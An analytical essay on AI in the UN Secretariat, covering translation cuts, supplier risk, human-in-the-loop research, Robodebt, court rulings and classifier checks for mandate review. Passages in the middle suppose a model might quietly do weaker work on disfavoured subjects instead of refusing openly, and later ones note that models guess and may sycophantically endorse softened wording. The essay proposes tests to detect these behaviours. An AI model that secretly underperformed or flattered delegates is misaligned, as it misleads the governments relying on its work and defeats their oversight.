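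The job cuts are well documented, but their link to AI is not. In December 2025 Global Issues' *UN Restructuring May Result in Over 2,600 Staff Reductions in the Secretariat* reported a proposal to abolish 2,681 posts, or 18.8 per cent of the total. More than half were already vacant, so at most 1,340 were filled. By May 2026 the Secretary-General put the reduction at 21 per cent of posts, according to the United Nations. Dujarric's "staff cut" of about 20 per cent probably also refers to posts. If so, far fewer than a fifth of the staff lost their jobs.

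Money explains most of this. The US ambassador to the UN told a Senate committee that member states had cut the budget by about 15 per cent, eliminating nearly 3,000 headquarters positions (Waltz, *Reforming the UN*, 2026). He did not mention AI in that testimony, but at another hearing he named AI and remote translation as ways to save on interpreters and translators (Inter Press Service, *US Aims at Heavy Staff & Budgetary Cuts*, 2026). The budget proposed for 2027 is another 1.2 per cent lower and abolishes more posts, so the pressure will continue. Even so, efficiency gains will not be enough to solve the cash shortage, according to Global Issues' *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (2026).

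Abdellaoui argues that AI can displace jobs without anyone being dismissed. Managers can leave posts empty when people retire and expect the remaining staff to cover the work with software. The large number of vacant posts on the list fits her description, but it would look the same if the UN had run out of money.

She also makes four claims about the work itself, and the evidence for them varies.

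She says that management has raised productivity standards partly because it expects technology to help, and asks whether anyone has counted the time translators spend finding and fixing the machine's errors. The rise in output has been measured, at least up to 2024, but management's reason for raising the standards is her assertion. Her question matters because a fair target depends on the answer. If checking a machine draft properly takes 60 per cent as long as translating from scratch, a translator can produce about 67 per cent more words a day. If managers double the target instead, the translator has time for only five-sixths of the checking, and the daily word count won't show what was left unchecked.

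Abdellaoui gives no figures for how quality differs across languages. In WHO's test of speech, interpretations into English averaged 51 per cent and those into Chinese 40. These results are weak evidence about written translation in 2026, but they do support her view that a single productivity standard for all six languages could be unfair.

Abdellaoui says translators know how to preserve deliberate ambiguity in negotiated phrases. No measurement supports the fear that machines will lose it, but a 1967 Security Council resolution shows why the loss would matter. It called for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English omits "the", which lets Israel argue that it need not leave all of them. The French has "des territoires", which most readers take to mean "from the territories". People wrote both versions, so human translation does not reliably preserve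 ambiguity. The UN could test quite cheaply whether its software does, because it has decades of such phrases in approved versions in six languages.

She asks who will have the skill to supervise machine translation in twenty years if new translators mainly approve its output. A shortage of revisers is only a prediction, but there is some evidence that training has already suffered. The United Nations reported in 2025 that it had greatly reduced or postponed training and outreach that it called crucial to the future of the language services, though it still held some recruitment examinations. It attributed the cuts to pressure on its core work, not to AI.

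The UN system's Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations, has issued two sets of guidance on AI. The board's *Framework for a Model Policy on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* is a general reference for organisations writing their own rules. The board recently endorsed a second framework for language services. According to Abdellaoui, this non-binding framework encourages managers to consult staff and acknowledges a risk of "de-professionalization of the workforce", but contains no guarantees about staffing, recruitment or workload.

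She has an interest in the outcome, as managers do. Her demand that the UN not automatically replace retiring staff with technology would make savings difficult even where a machine did the job as well. But she also wants independently verified standards for each language, which would help whichever side is right.

### Errors that readers would miss

The WHO test involved a specialised product from 2025. A secretariat that relies on a general language model for answers and summaries also needs to know how often the model gives a guess when it lacks the information.

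Suppose delegates put 1,000 factual questions to each of two systems, and both answer 700 correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of the other 300 and responds "I don't know" to the rest. It therefore gives 180 wrong answers, and about one in five of its answers is false. The second guesses wrongly on only 5 per cent of the 300, so it gives 15 wrong answers, or about one in fifty. A secretariat might well prefer a model that answers somewhat fewer questions correctly but rarely guesses, since a small mission cannot easily check the answers it receives. Both systems should guess less when they can look up the relevant document, but a secretariat would have to test rival models on its own files to find out how much less.

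Anyone can detect guessing by checking the answer, but it would be harder to notice if a model did worse work on some subjects than on others without any warning. Language models openly refuse some requests, but a model whose training had discouraged it from dealing with a subject might produce a poor report on it instead of refusing.

Nobody has shown that a model quietly does poor work on UN tasks, but it could happen on subjects a secretariat handles, such as sanctions, weapons or the return of refugees. If a model did a third less research than usual on one of these, delegates would see only a short report. Human officials also stall on work they dislike, but the case for keeping them rests largely on their objecting openly, whereas a machine that quietly does a poor job obstructs the order without warning anyone.

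A secretariat could test whether a country's name or the stated purpose affects a model's work by giving it the same file twice, changing only that detail, and having people grade both results without knowing which was which. If the model did 80 per cent of the graded items satisfactorily in one version and 70 per cent in the other, the secretariat would need about 290 items in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A large organisation could do this once for each new model, but would struggle to do it for every pair of countries.

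### Who builds and hosts the system

That last test matters most to governments that distrust the model's maker. WHO looked for a product that could interpret all six languages without human help. Apart from one supplier that the World Trade Organization had recently assessed, it found only two that met its conditions. Both are American, and only Wordly replied. WHO's list of questions to study before adopting such a system included dependence on a near-monopoly and the politics of where AI comes from.

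An international body that depends on one company's technology risks losing access to it. After the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the court still decided to move to German office software. A secretariat that relied on one company's model for translation and drafting would have more to lose than email if it were cut off. Using such a model could also put confidential drafts at risk. A 1946 convention makes the UN's documents inviolable wherever they are, but that legal right gives limited protection if a foreign company's computers process them.

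Rival governments have said little in public about whose model the Secretariat should use. Logvinov did not object to the uses he listed, and called AI a tool in the user's hands, not a replacement for a person. The United States wants more automation to save money. *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reports that Washington has also made paying billions of dollars in dues conditional on further cost-cutting and on moves to counter China's influence at the UN. None of these demands concerns the choice of supplier. But if the Secretariat automated under American pressure and bought American systems, Chinese diplomats could reasonably suspect that the purchase also gave the United States influence.

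A public body can build its own system, as the European Commission's translation service is doing with a language model for all 24 official EU languages (DG Translation, 2026). The UN has only six official languages, but it is short of money, and its members would have to agree on who would train the model and on what data. It would be cheaper to download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters, and run it on the UN's own computers. No supplier could then switch it off or read the documents, but any bias from its training would remain.

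How much it matters who built the machine depends on the task. Governments that distrust the maker can check the machine's translations, because Chinese diplomats will read the Chinese text and Russian diplomats the Russian one, and both have reason to object to wording that disadvantages their country. A machine's summary of 193 governments' replies gets no such check unless some delegation also reads the replies.

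## Whether people who rely on machines still decide

When journalists asked whether machines were replacing UN staff, the Secretary-General's spokesperson promised that there is always a human in the loop. Many governments make the same promise to their citizens. A person reviews the machine's output and may reject it, so the decision formally stays with a human. Researchers have studied for years how well such reviewers do. They have mostly studied individual officials handling individual cases, where one can often find out later whether the official or the machine was right.

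### What reviewers miss

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills and guidelines that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. An agency can get around such a rule by having somebody sign each decision. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, which helps only if officials use it well. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

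Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. He thinks the policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies blame junior staff for the results. He would instead require an agency to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the planned human check work, and to get public approval before using either.

Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, London police who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were.

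Reviewers sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate see a risk score from a computer model. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines a period when a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the machine's output has much less chance of noticing an error.

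Experienced people can also trust advice too little. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an experiment in which 70 national security professionals relied less on an algorithm's forecasts than 301 laypeople did. The professionals heavily discounted any advice, so the cause was probably overconfidence in their own judgement rather than a special dislike of machines. A veteran ambassador might well behave the same way.

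### Accepting the advice that suits

Reviewers who reject some of a machine's advice may reject the wrong parts. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If participants trusted machines more than human experts, they would have followed the algorithm more often. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign of this in their first sample of 605 people or their second of 904. The comparison could not show whether people trusted both sources too much.

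The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. They suggest that a recent scandal had made officials wary. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families, many from immigrant backgrounds, of childcare benefit fraud. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not confirm it because they had not tested civil servants before the scandal.

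An overall acceptance rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose officials follow 90 of 100 warnings about foreign applicants and 60 of 100 about local ones. If the warnings are equally accurate for both groups, the officials are holding foreigners to a stricter standard. Overall, they reject a quarter of the warnings, which looks like independent judgement. An auditor would find the double standard only by comparing the rejection rates for the two groups.

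*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that American judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants awaiting trial, followed them 70 per cent of the time. This figure alone does not measure the tool's influence, because judges would have reached many of the same decisions without it. In sentencing, the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race help predict when a judge will depart from an algorithm's advice. Green cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

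Some departures from an algorithm's advice are easier to defend. Youth may raise a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending while making them less to blame, and a tool that predicts only risk cannot weigh the two. Some judges also do better than the algorithm. These judges clearly still decide, but people who have the right to override a machine will not necessarily use that right to correct its errors.

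### People and machines together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as human-in-the-loop rules usually require.

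In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, which includes language models. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
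| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People therefore do better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. If results follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.35 puts the average combined result at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results. Only 171 of the newer effect sizes include a measurement of AI alone, so this estimate is less certain than the estimated gain over people alone.

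In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended mostly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, working together produced better results than either achieved alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the machine.

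In one example, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. If the people with advice overruled the AI on 20 reviews out of 100, they must have been right on 8 of them and wrong on 12. So they did still decide, but on this task they would have scored higher, at 73 per cent, by approving every verdict without looking. When the task used photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73, and the two together 90.

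The type of task also matters. The 2024 analysis found losses when people chose from a fixed set of options and a possible gain when they created something, such as text or an image. The gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, because those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

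AI agents did nearly all the staff work for the newer analysis, from finding 15,495 records to extracting the numbers from 420 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three stages and had a different AI model check more. Even if they had found no errors in the 30 papers at one stage, the true error rate at that stage could still have been almost 10 per cent. Some of the best evidence on whether people can supervise machines therefore depends on a fairly small human check of AI work.

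Few of these experiments include deliberate errors to test whether people catch them. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran one that did in 2025, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from a version of ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, although all of them were free to ignore the advice.

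Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that could make the remaining ones harder to catch. If one summary in a thousand contains a serious error and an official reviews 20 a day, the official will see one about every ten working weeks. Few people would stay alert for that long. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with diplomats.

### Robodebt

All these experiments had a reviewer. The Australian government expected its Robodebt scheme to save money by removing most of the people who had done the checking. The scheme just compared two databases and then did a division, without any advanced AI.

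Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office instead holds the pay that employers report, often for a whole year. The Department of Human Services had compared the two for years, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints. Officers used to review about 20,000 of the largest discrepancies a year. Before raising a debt, they would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask employers for detailed pay records.

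The department began testing a new process in 2015 and put it fully online in September 2016. A computer found the discrepancies and sent each person a letter asking for an explanation. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread the pay evenly over the period, calculated a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging the annual pay of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The system would calculate that the person had failed to report A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

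The department planned to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Officers had been reviewing 20,000 files a year, and at that rate the work would have taken them 43 years. The new system sent 20,000 letters a week.

Recipients now had to do the checking, and sometimes had to prove what they had earned five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent had made contact at all. Others were in the loop but were asked the wrong question. They logged in and confirmed the annual figure, which was often right, without knowing that the system would use their answer to calculate a false debt.

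By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those with debts under the online system. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase. Over the whole scheme, 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

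Several checks above the level of individual cases also failed. In 2014, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging, stated that no new legislation was needed, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. The committee's ministers approved it as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

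According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a senior official at Human Services intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the proposal. Another official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog who investigated the scheme in 2017 and found that it complied with the law. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The scheme ended in late 2019, shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

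Automation bias explains little of this. Usually no official was involved in individual cases, and the officials who misled others did so for their own reasons. The ministers had full formal authority and were given a paper written by people, but it left out the most important fact. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that future proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. It also called for a clear way to appeal against automated decisions, and for agencies to listen properly to front-line staff.

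### Where courts draw the line

Whether a machine's output counts as a decision can determine what rights people have against it. Two courts have answered in nearly opposite ways.

The European case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after seeing a poor score. European data protection law generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

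In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

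The same court went further in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer whom a telephone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It held that people have a right to an explanation, in terms they can understand, of how an automated assessment used their data. A complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

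In 2014 the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter that appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, but the tax office then demanded more interest. An officer had typed some details into a template, and a computer had generated the letter. The tax office argued that nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest. In 2018 two of three Federal Court judges agreed. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it, and that the letter was only an expression. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

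The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the law had to adapt to automated systems, and that an authority should not be able to disown a letter that looked to everybody like its decision. His objection is strong because, under the majority's test, an agency can benefit from not thinking. Australian social security law avoids part of the problem by treating a computer program's decisions as those of the head of the department.

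The Australian majority asked whether anyone had thought about the matter, while the European court asked what determined the outcome in practice. The European test is more useful for judging whether reviewers still decide, because it considers more than whether a person signed the decision. But it does not settle how much reliance is too much. It is easy to apply to a lender that refuses everyone below a certain score, but harder to apply to an official who departs from one recommendation in five. European data protection law also protects individuals, not states, so a government could not use it to challenge an assembly's resolution.

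### Systems that only inform

The European test depends on how people actually use a machine's output, and governments seldom publish that information. In November 2025 Canada released a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry for *Bureaucratic Silences*. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, and many only find, summarise or draft documents.

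Das and colleagues argue that such systems still shift officials' discretion "from interpretation to verification". An official who once read a file and formed a view now receives a summary and checks whether it is right. One Canadian system highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers. The officer still decides, but the software has already highlighted certain facts as important. Officers who all use the same software may also start to read files in the same way.

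They inferred that the systems narrow officials' views from descriptions of the systems, without observing anyone using them. A department could test this by giving officers the same files with and without the highlighting and comparing which facts they mention in the reasons they give for their decisions.

The study offers firmer evidence about what the register omits. One border agency tool searches 28 banks of personal data and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. Its entry contains almost no information about how officers use the flags, so readers cannot tell whether officers treat them as hints or as orders. The entries also rarely include details of the training staff receive.

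Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for *From Tool to Agent*. The doctors used AI for suggestions but made the final decisions themselves. The bankers had to tell customers that software had approved or refused a loan, and remained responsible for explaining a decision they had not made. In other workplaces, everybody had come to expect workers to follow the AI's recommendations. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each arrangement is, but the bankers' position is close to that of a diplomat who has to defend at home a text based on a machine's analysis.

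Office rules can produce the same effect without any change in the software. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner point out that machine outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules. For example, if busy officials must write a page of reasons to reject a recommendation but can accept it with a click, they will accept more recommendations. The UN's emergency fund has a mild version of this, since it requires a reason for any grant outside the usual range.

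### From caseworkers to assemblies

Some international decisions closely resemble those in the experiments. The head of an emergency fund decides alone on grants, and an interviewer for the UN refugee agency judges one family at a time. The findings about single officials apply almost directly to both, and to UN translators who check machine drafts.

A great advantage of an assembly of states is that its members have opposed interests and their own experts. If a summary misstates Brazil's position, Brazil will object, even if the other delegates are tired. The formal models of advice predict the same, since advisers with opposed biases have reason to expose each other's errors.

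Having many readers also helps, provided that they are independent. Suppose a machine's summary omits an important point that is nobody's particular concern, and each of 193 delegations has a 1 per cent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 86 per cent. But if 180 of them rely on the same model to read the documents, and it overlooks the omitted point, only 13 independent readers remain and the chance falls to 12 per cent.

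On most subjects, governments accept the machine findings that suit them, but some other government usually wants to believe the opposite and will look for flaws. This opposition does not protect people whom no delegation represents. Governments might disagree about nearly everything in a migration agreement and still all accept a machine's exaggerated estimate of how many migrants commit crimes. The whole assembly would then be showing selective adherence, like a prejudiced caseworker whom no one opposes.

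*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on machines, while having to answer to others made them rely less. Delegates answer to their capitals, which should make them careful about anything that affects their own country, but they have much less reason to check the rest of the text. Many treaty talks also end in a rush, when a delegate may have an hour to read a new draft and no time to consult anyone.

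The experiments apply least well to choices about values, because they score people against a right answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake. When a government rejects a machine's proposal for sharing the costs of a treaty, no later fact will show that the government was mistaken about what it wanted. So the finding that people often worsen the results of a machine that outperforms them is a reason to be careful about overruling its forecasts, but not a reason to let it make choices about values.

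Robodebt's Cabinet committee may resemble an assembly more closely than any caseworker does. Its members were busy generalists who approved many proposals written by others. They also had rival experts, since one department's lawyers had doubts about the other department's plan. But both departments answered to the same government, which wanted the savings, and the warning disappeared before the ministers saw the proposal. An official would find it harder to bury such a warning if the doubting lawyers worked for another country that expected to lose from the plan.

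## What a workable division of labour would require

A body that promises human oversight of its machines needs a way to check whether that oversight exists. The table lists ten conditions for an international body that gives preparatory work to machines and keeps the decisions for its members. Each condition has a drawback, and some of them conflict. A body with one narrow task, such as circulating postal notices, could do without several.

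| Condition | What goes wrong without it | What it costs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members list the decisions that only people may make | Choices about values pass as technical settings | Slower action and arguments over the list | Pick past decisions at random and find out who made them |
| People set the question and the criteria | The machine answers whatever is easiest to measure | Long meetings before the work starts | Compare the date of the criteria with the date of the results |
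| Every claim has a traceable source | Readers cannot tell a fact from a guess | Slower drafting, and trouble with confidential sources | Follow a random sample of references |
| The body uses several independently built systems | One supplier's error or interest reaches everybody | More contracts, and more disagreements to settle | Count the errors that the systems share |
| Experts audit what the machine left out | An accurate summary misleads by omission | Time spent reading rejected material | Publish the rate of serious omissions in a random sample |
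| Reviewers have the time and power to refuse | Approval becomes a formality | Fewer cases handled per day | Plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch |
| Quality is equal across official languages | Some members negotiate from worse texts | Extra human revision for the weaker languages | Publish error rates for each language |
| Small delegations have full access | Large missions gain most from the machine | Training and help | Set the same task for large and small missions |
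| Automatic triggers expire | An old rule keeps acting in new conditions | Protection lapses if nobody renews it | Look for the expiry date and the record behind each renewal |
| Staff can work without the machine | A fault, a sanction or a price rise stops the work | Paying for skills that seem unnecessary | Switch the machine off for a day |

### Reserved decisions and the question asked

The reserved list is hardest to write for choices that look technical, such as the threshold for a flood payment. Naming particular acts, such as ending a mandate, changing a payment threshold or refusing somebody refugee protection, would be safer than reserving "political questions". The list would still miss things, so any member should be able to propose an addition. A hostile government could then slow the work by proposing hundreds, unless members limited how many each could propose in a year.

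Control over the question matters because a machine can answer a badly chosen question very well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a UN project to map what evaluations had found about development work. People rightly chose the themes and set the inclusion rules before piloting language models to label the texts. But the rules admitted only about a quarter of the roughly 4,000 evaluations published from 2021 to 2024. That is a larger omission than any labelling error is likely to cause, so an audit of omissions should also cover the choices of the people who wrote the rules.

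### How governments approve climate summaries

Governments already closely control one large synthesis of research, the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel's 195 member governments approve the outline of each report before the authors begin. Scientists write the chapters and answer comments from experts and governments. The 2021 report on the physical science received about 78,000 comments. The governments then meet to approve a summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that their chapters do not support. The summary cites the supporting section of the report for each main finding.

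Governments and scientists therefore each have a veto. Governments can keep a sentence out of the summary even if it is true, but scientists should be able to stop them from adding a false one. In 2014 governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had also deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The deleted material stayed in the full report, so anyone could compare the two.

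This control is slow. In 2021 the governments took two weeks to approve about thirty pages, or about three per working day. At that pace, approving a two-page summary of each of the 1,100 reports that the UN Secretariat publishes in a year would take 733 working days, nearly three years. Long sessions also favour large delegations. The meeting on the panel's 2023 synthesis report ran two days over, and some delegates from developing countries had to leave before the end.

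A machine could draft the chapters faster, but a person would still have to hold the authors' veto. Language models tend to agree with their users, so a model might endorse a softer sentence as accurate if a delegate pressed for it. The panel's method depends on people who know the evidence and will contradict a government in front of other governments. This method suits a few important texts that governments will rely on for years, but it would be impractical for a weekly briefing.

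### Resolution 80/251

Most of the ten conditions matter for a list the UN is now preparing. On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/251, on how members create, carry out and review mandates. The vote was 168 to 4, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026). The resolution, *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), reserves decisions on mandates for member states. It requires any tools that use AI to have "appropriate safeguards and effective human oversight", but defines neither.

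The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to identify, by the end of December 2026, mandates that are inactive, duplicative or fully implemented. A working group open to all members is to consider the list by the end of March 2027. Under the resolution, a mandate stays valid until the UN has fully carried it out or it expires, unless members decide otherwise, so being on the list does not end it.

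The members also exempted from the review mandates in the UN Charter, those that set universal norms or create institutions, and those on ongoing political situations that affect international peace and security. If a machine sorted 4,000 texts into exempt and reviewable, it would be making choices that governments care about before the review had begun, so people need to read the exempt texts as well.

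People control the criteria. According to a United Nations transcript of a meeting on 2 June, the co-chairs asked members what criteria they could agon for reviewing mandates. The least developed countries objected that members were to settle the criteria by August but would not receive the Secretary-General's list until December. They feared that criteria written before members had the evidence would not fit it. Their worry is reasonable, but governments that saw the list first could write criteria to protect their favourite mandates. Trying out the criteria on perhaps fifty texts would reduce both problems, and the co-chairs have planned to pilot some of the review methods.

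### What the Secretariat has disclosed

Member states had asked about AI and data tools by October 2025, according to IISD, a think tank that reports on UN negotiations. Officials have since described the tools only in general terms. In June 2026, Under-Secretary-General Guy Ryder told the working group that staff would use "data analytics with appropriate human review" to link past resolutions to their costs and activities, according to a United Nations transcript. He did not say whether this included a language model. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2026), a progress report from May, adds that delegates will get figures on the length, frequency and similarity of resolutions. These sources do not establish whether AI is choosing candidates for the December list.

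Officials have said more about the mandate registry, which they are expanding as the basis for the list. In July Ayaka Suzuki, who heads the secretariat for the UN80 reforms, showed the working group how it would link each mandate to reports, budgets and results. Her example was a resolution that asked the UN's drugs and crime office to promote sports programmes. The office cites that resolution along with about 80 other mandates, which all share a budget of $1.6 million. That is an average of about $20,000 per mandate. A reader could follow the link to check the shared budget, but would not find what the sports work itself costs.

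The Secretariat has finished a related review of its own reports, which went badly for reasons unrelated to machines. Staff examined more than 600 series of reports and concluded that they could combine fewer than 5 per cent with others and change the frequency or format of about 10 per cent. In the United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review*, an automatic transcript of the July meeting, delegate after delegate asked which reports these were and how the Secretariat had chosen them. Suzuki explained that more than twenty UN entities had assessed the reports, most of which write such reports themselves. An American delegate asked whether these assessments would identify similar reports by different entities. Suzuki replied that her team had also made an overall assessment, but had deferred to the entities as experts on their subjects.

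An office has an interest in finding its own reports necessary, so human reviewers need independence as much as machines do. The members also could not check the percentages they received, because they were not given the list behind them.

Suzuki estimated that the changes would save 700,000 words this year, and Japan's delegate asked what share of the total that was. It is about 6 per cent of the words in the 1,100 published reports, or 49 of the 860 hours of reading. It is closer to 3 per cent for all of the more than 2,000 reports that the Secretariat says it prepared in 2024.

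After checking which mandates were relevant to their work, Secretariat entities cite on average 30 per cent fewer of them in their plans for 2027, according to the United Nations. The check did not end any mandates, but it should make duplication easier to see. It also fits Eugene Chen's argument at casquebleu that governments should ask which offices carry out mandates, and how, instead of reviewing the texts again.

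### Checking 4,000 texts

Suppose the Secretariat used a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to find redundant mandates. The United Nations' *UN Mandate Source Registry* has listed 3,959 source documents, which make about 8 million pairs. An official who spent five minutes comparing each pair would need about 380 working years. A program could compare them all, but if it wrongly matched 5 per cent of the pairs, it would produce about 400,000 false matches. The program would have to narrow down the pairs first and then give one verdict on each text.

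Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of 4,000 texts are redundant, and that the program correctly classifies 95 per cent of the redundant texts and 95 per cent of the needed ones.

- Of the 400 redundant texts, the program flags 380 and misses 20.
- Of the 3,600 needed texts, it wrongly flags 5 per cent, or 180.
- It therefore flags 560 texts, and 32 per cent of those flags are wrong.

A program that is right 95 per cent of the time would thus be wrong about nearly a third of the mandates it proposed to end. That share depends heavily on how many texts are redundant, as the table shows for the same program.

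| Share of texts that are redundant | Texts flagged | Wrong flags | Redundant texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 560 | 180 (32%) | 20 |
| 5% | 380 | 190 (50%) | 10 |
| 1% | 236 | 198 (84%) | 2 |

Ten per cent may be too high, since the 2025 mandate review found that only about 50 of several thousand budget citations were to mandates that appeared inactive. The Secretariat should therefore measure how often the flags are wrong before it shows the list to governments.

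Somebody would have to read every flagged text. Resolutions adopted in 2024 averaged more than 3,000 words, according to the United Nations, so reading one beside its supposed duplicate takes about 25 minutes. To judge soundly whether the two are duplicates, the reader would also have to ask the offices that do the work. If each flag took two hours, all 560 would take 1,120 hours.

The other 3,440 texts are harder to check because the program has not identified a duplicate, so the reader has to search for one. Checking a random sample of 300 at four hours each would take 1,200 hours, bringing the whole check to 2,320 hours, or about four months for four officials. Even with this much human checking, the program would save most of the work of reviewing all 4,000 texts by hand, which would take nearly seven times as long at four hours each.

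If the program had missed 20 redundant texts, the sample would probably contain one or two of them. If the sample contained none, the Secretariat could be 95 per cent confident that the program had missed no more than about 30. That is good enough, because keeping a redundant mandate wastes some money and paper, whereas wrongly ending a needed one could stop a programme.

Reading the flags protects needed mandates only if the readers catch the wrong ones. To test this, the Secretariat could secretly add 50 texts that experts had already judged necessary to the flagged texts. If the readers approved ten of them for retirement, they would be letting through a fifth of the wrong flags. About 36 of the 180 wrong flags would then reach governments, on a list of 416. Readers who did that badly would need more time for each text, or an easier way to reject a flag than writing a page of reasons.

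A second, independently built system could help. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, both systems would wrongly flag only 9 of the 3,600 needed texts, though they would also both flag only 361 of the 400 redundant ones. If they shared most of their errors, they might both flag 150 or more of the needed texts, and their agreement would be weak evidence that a text was redundant. The Secretariat would find out how much the errors overlapped by comparing the systems' results on texts its staff had already checked.

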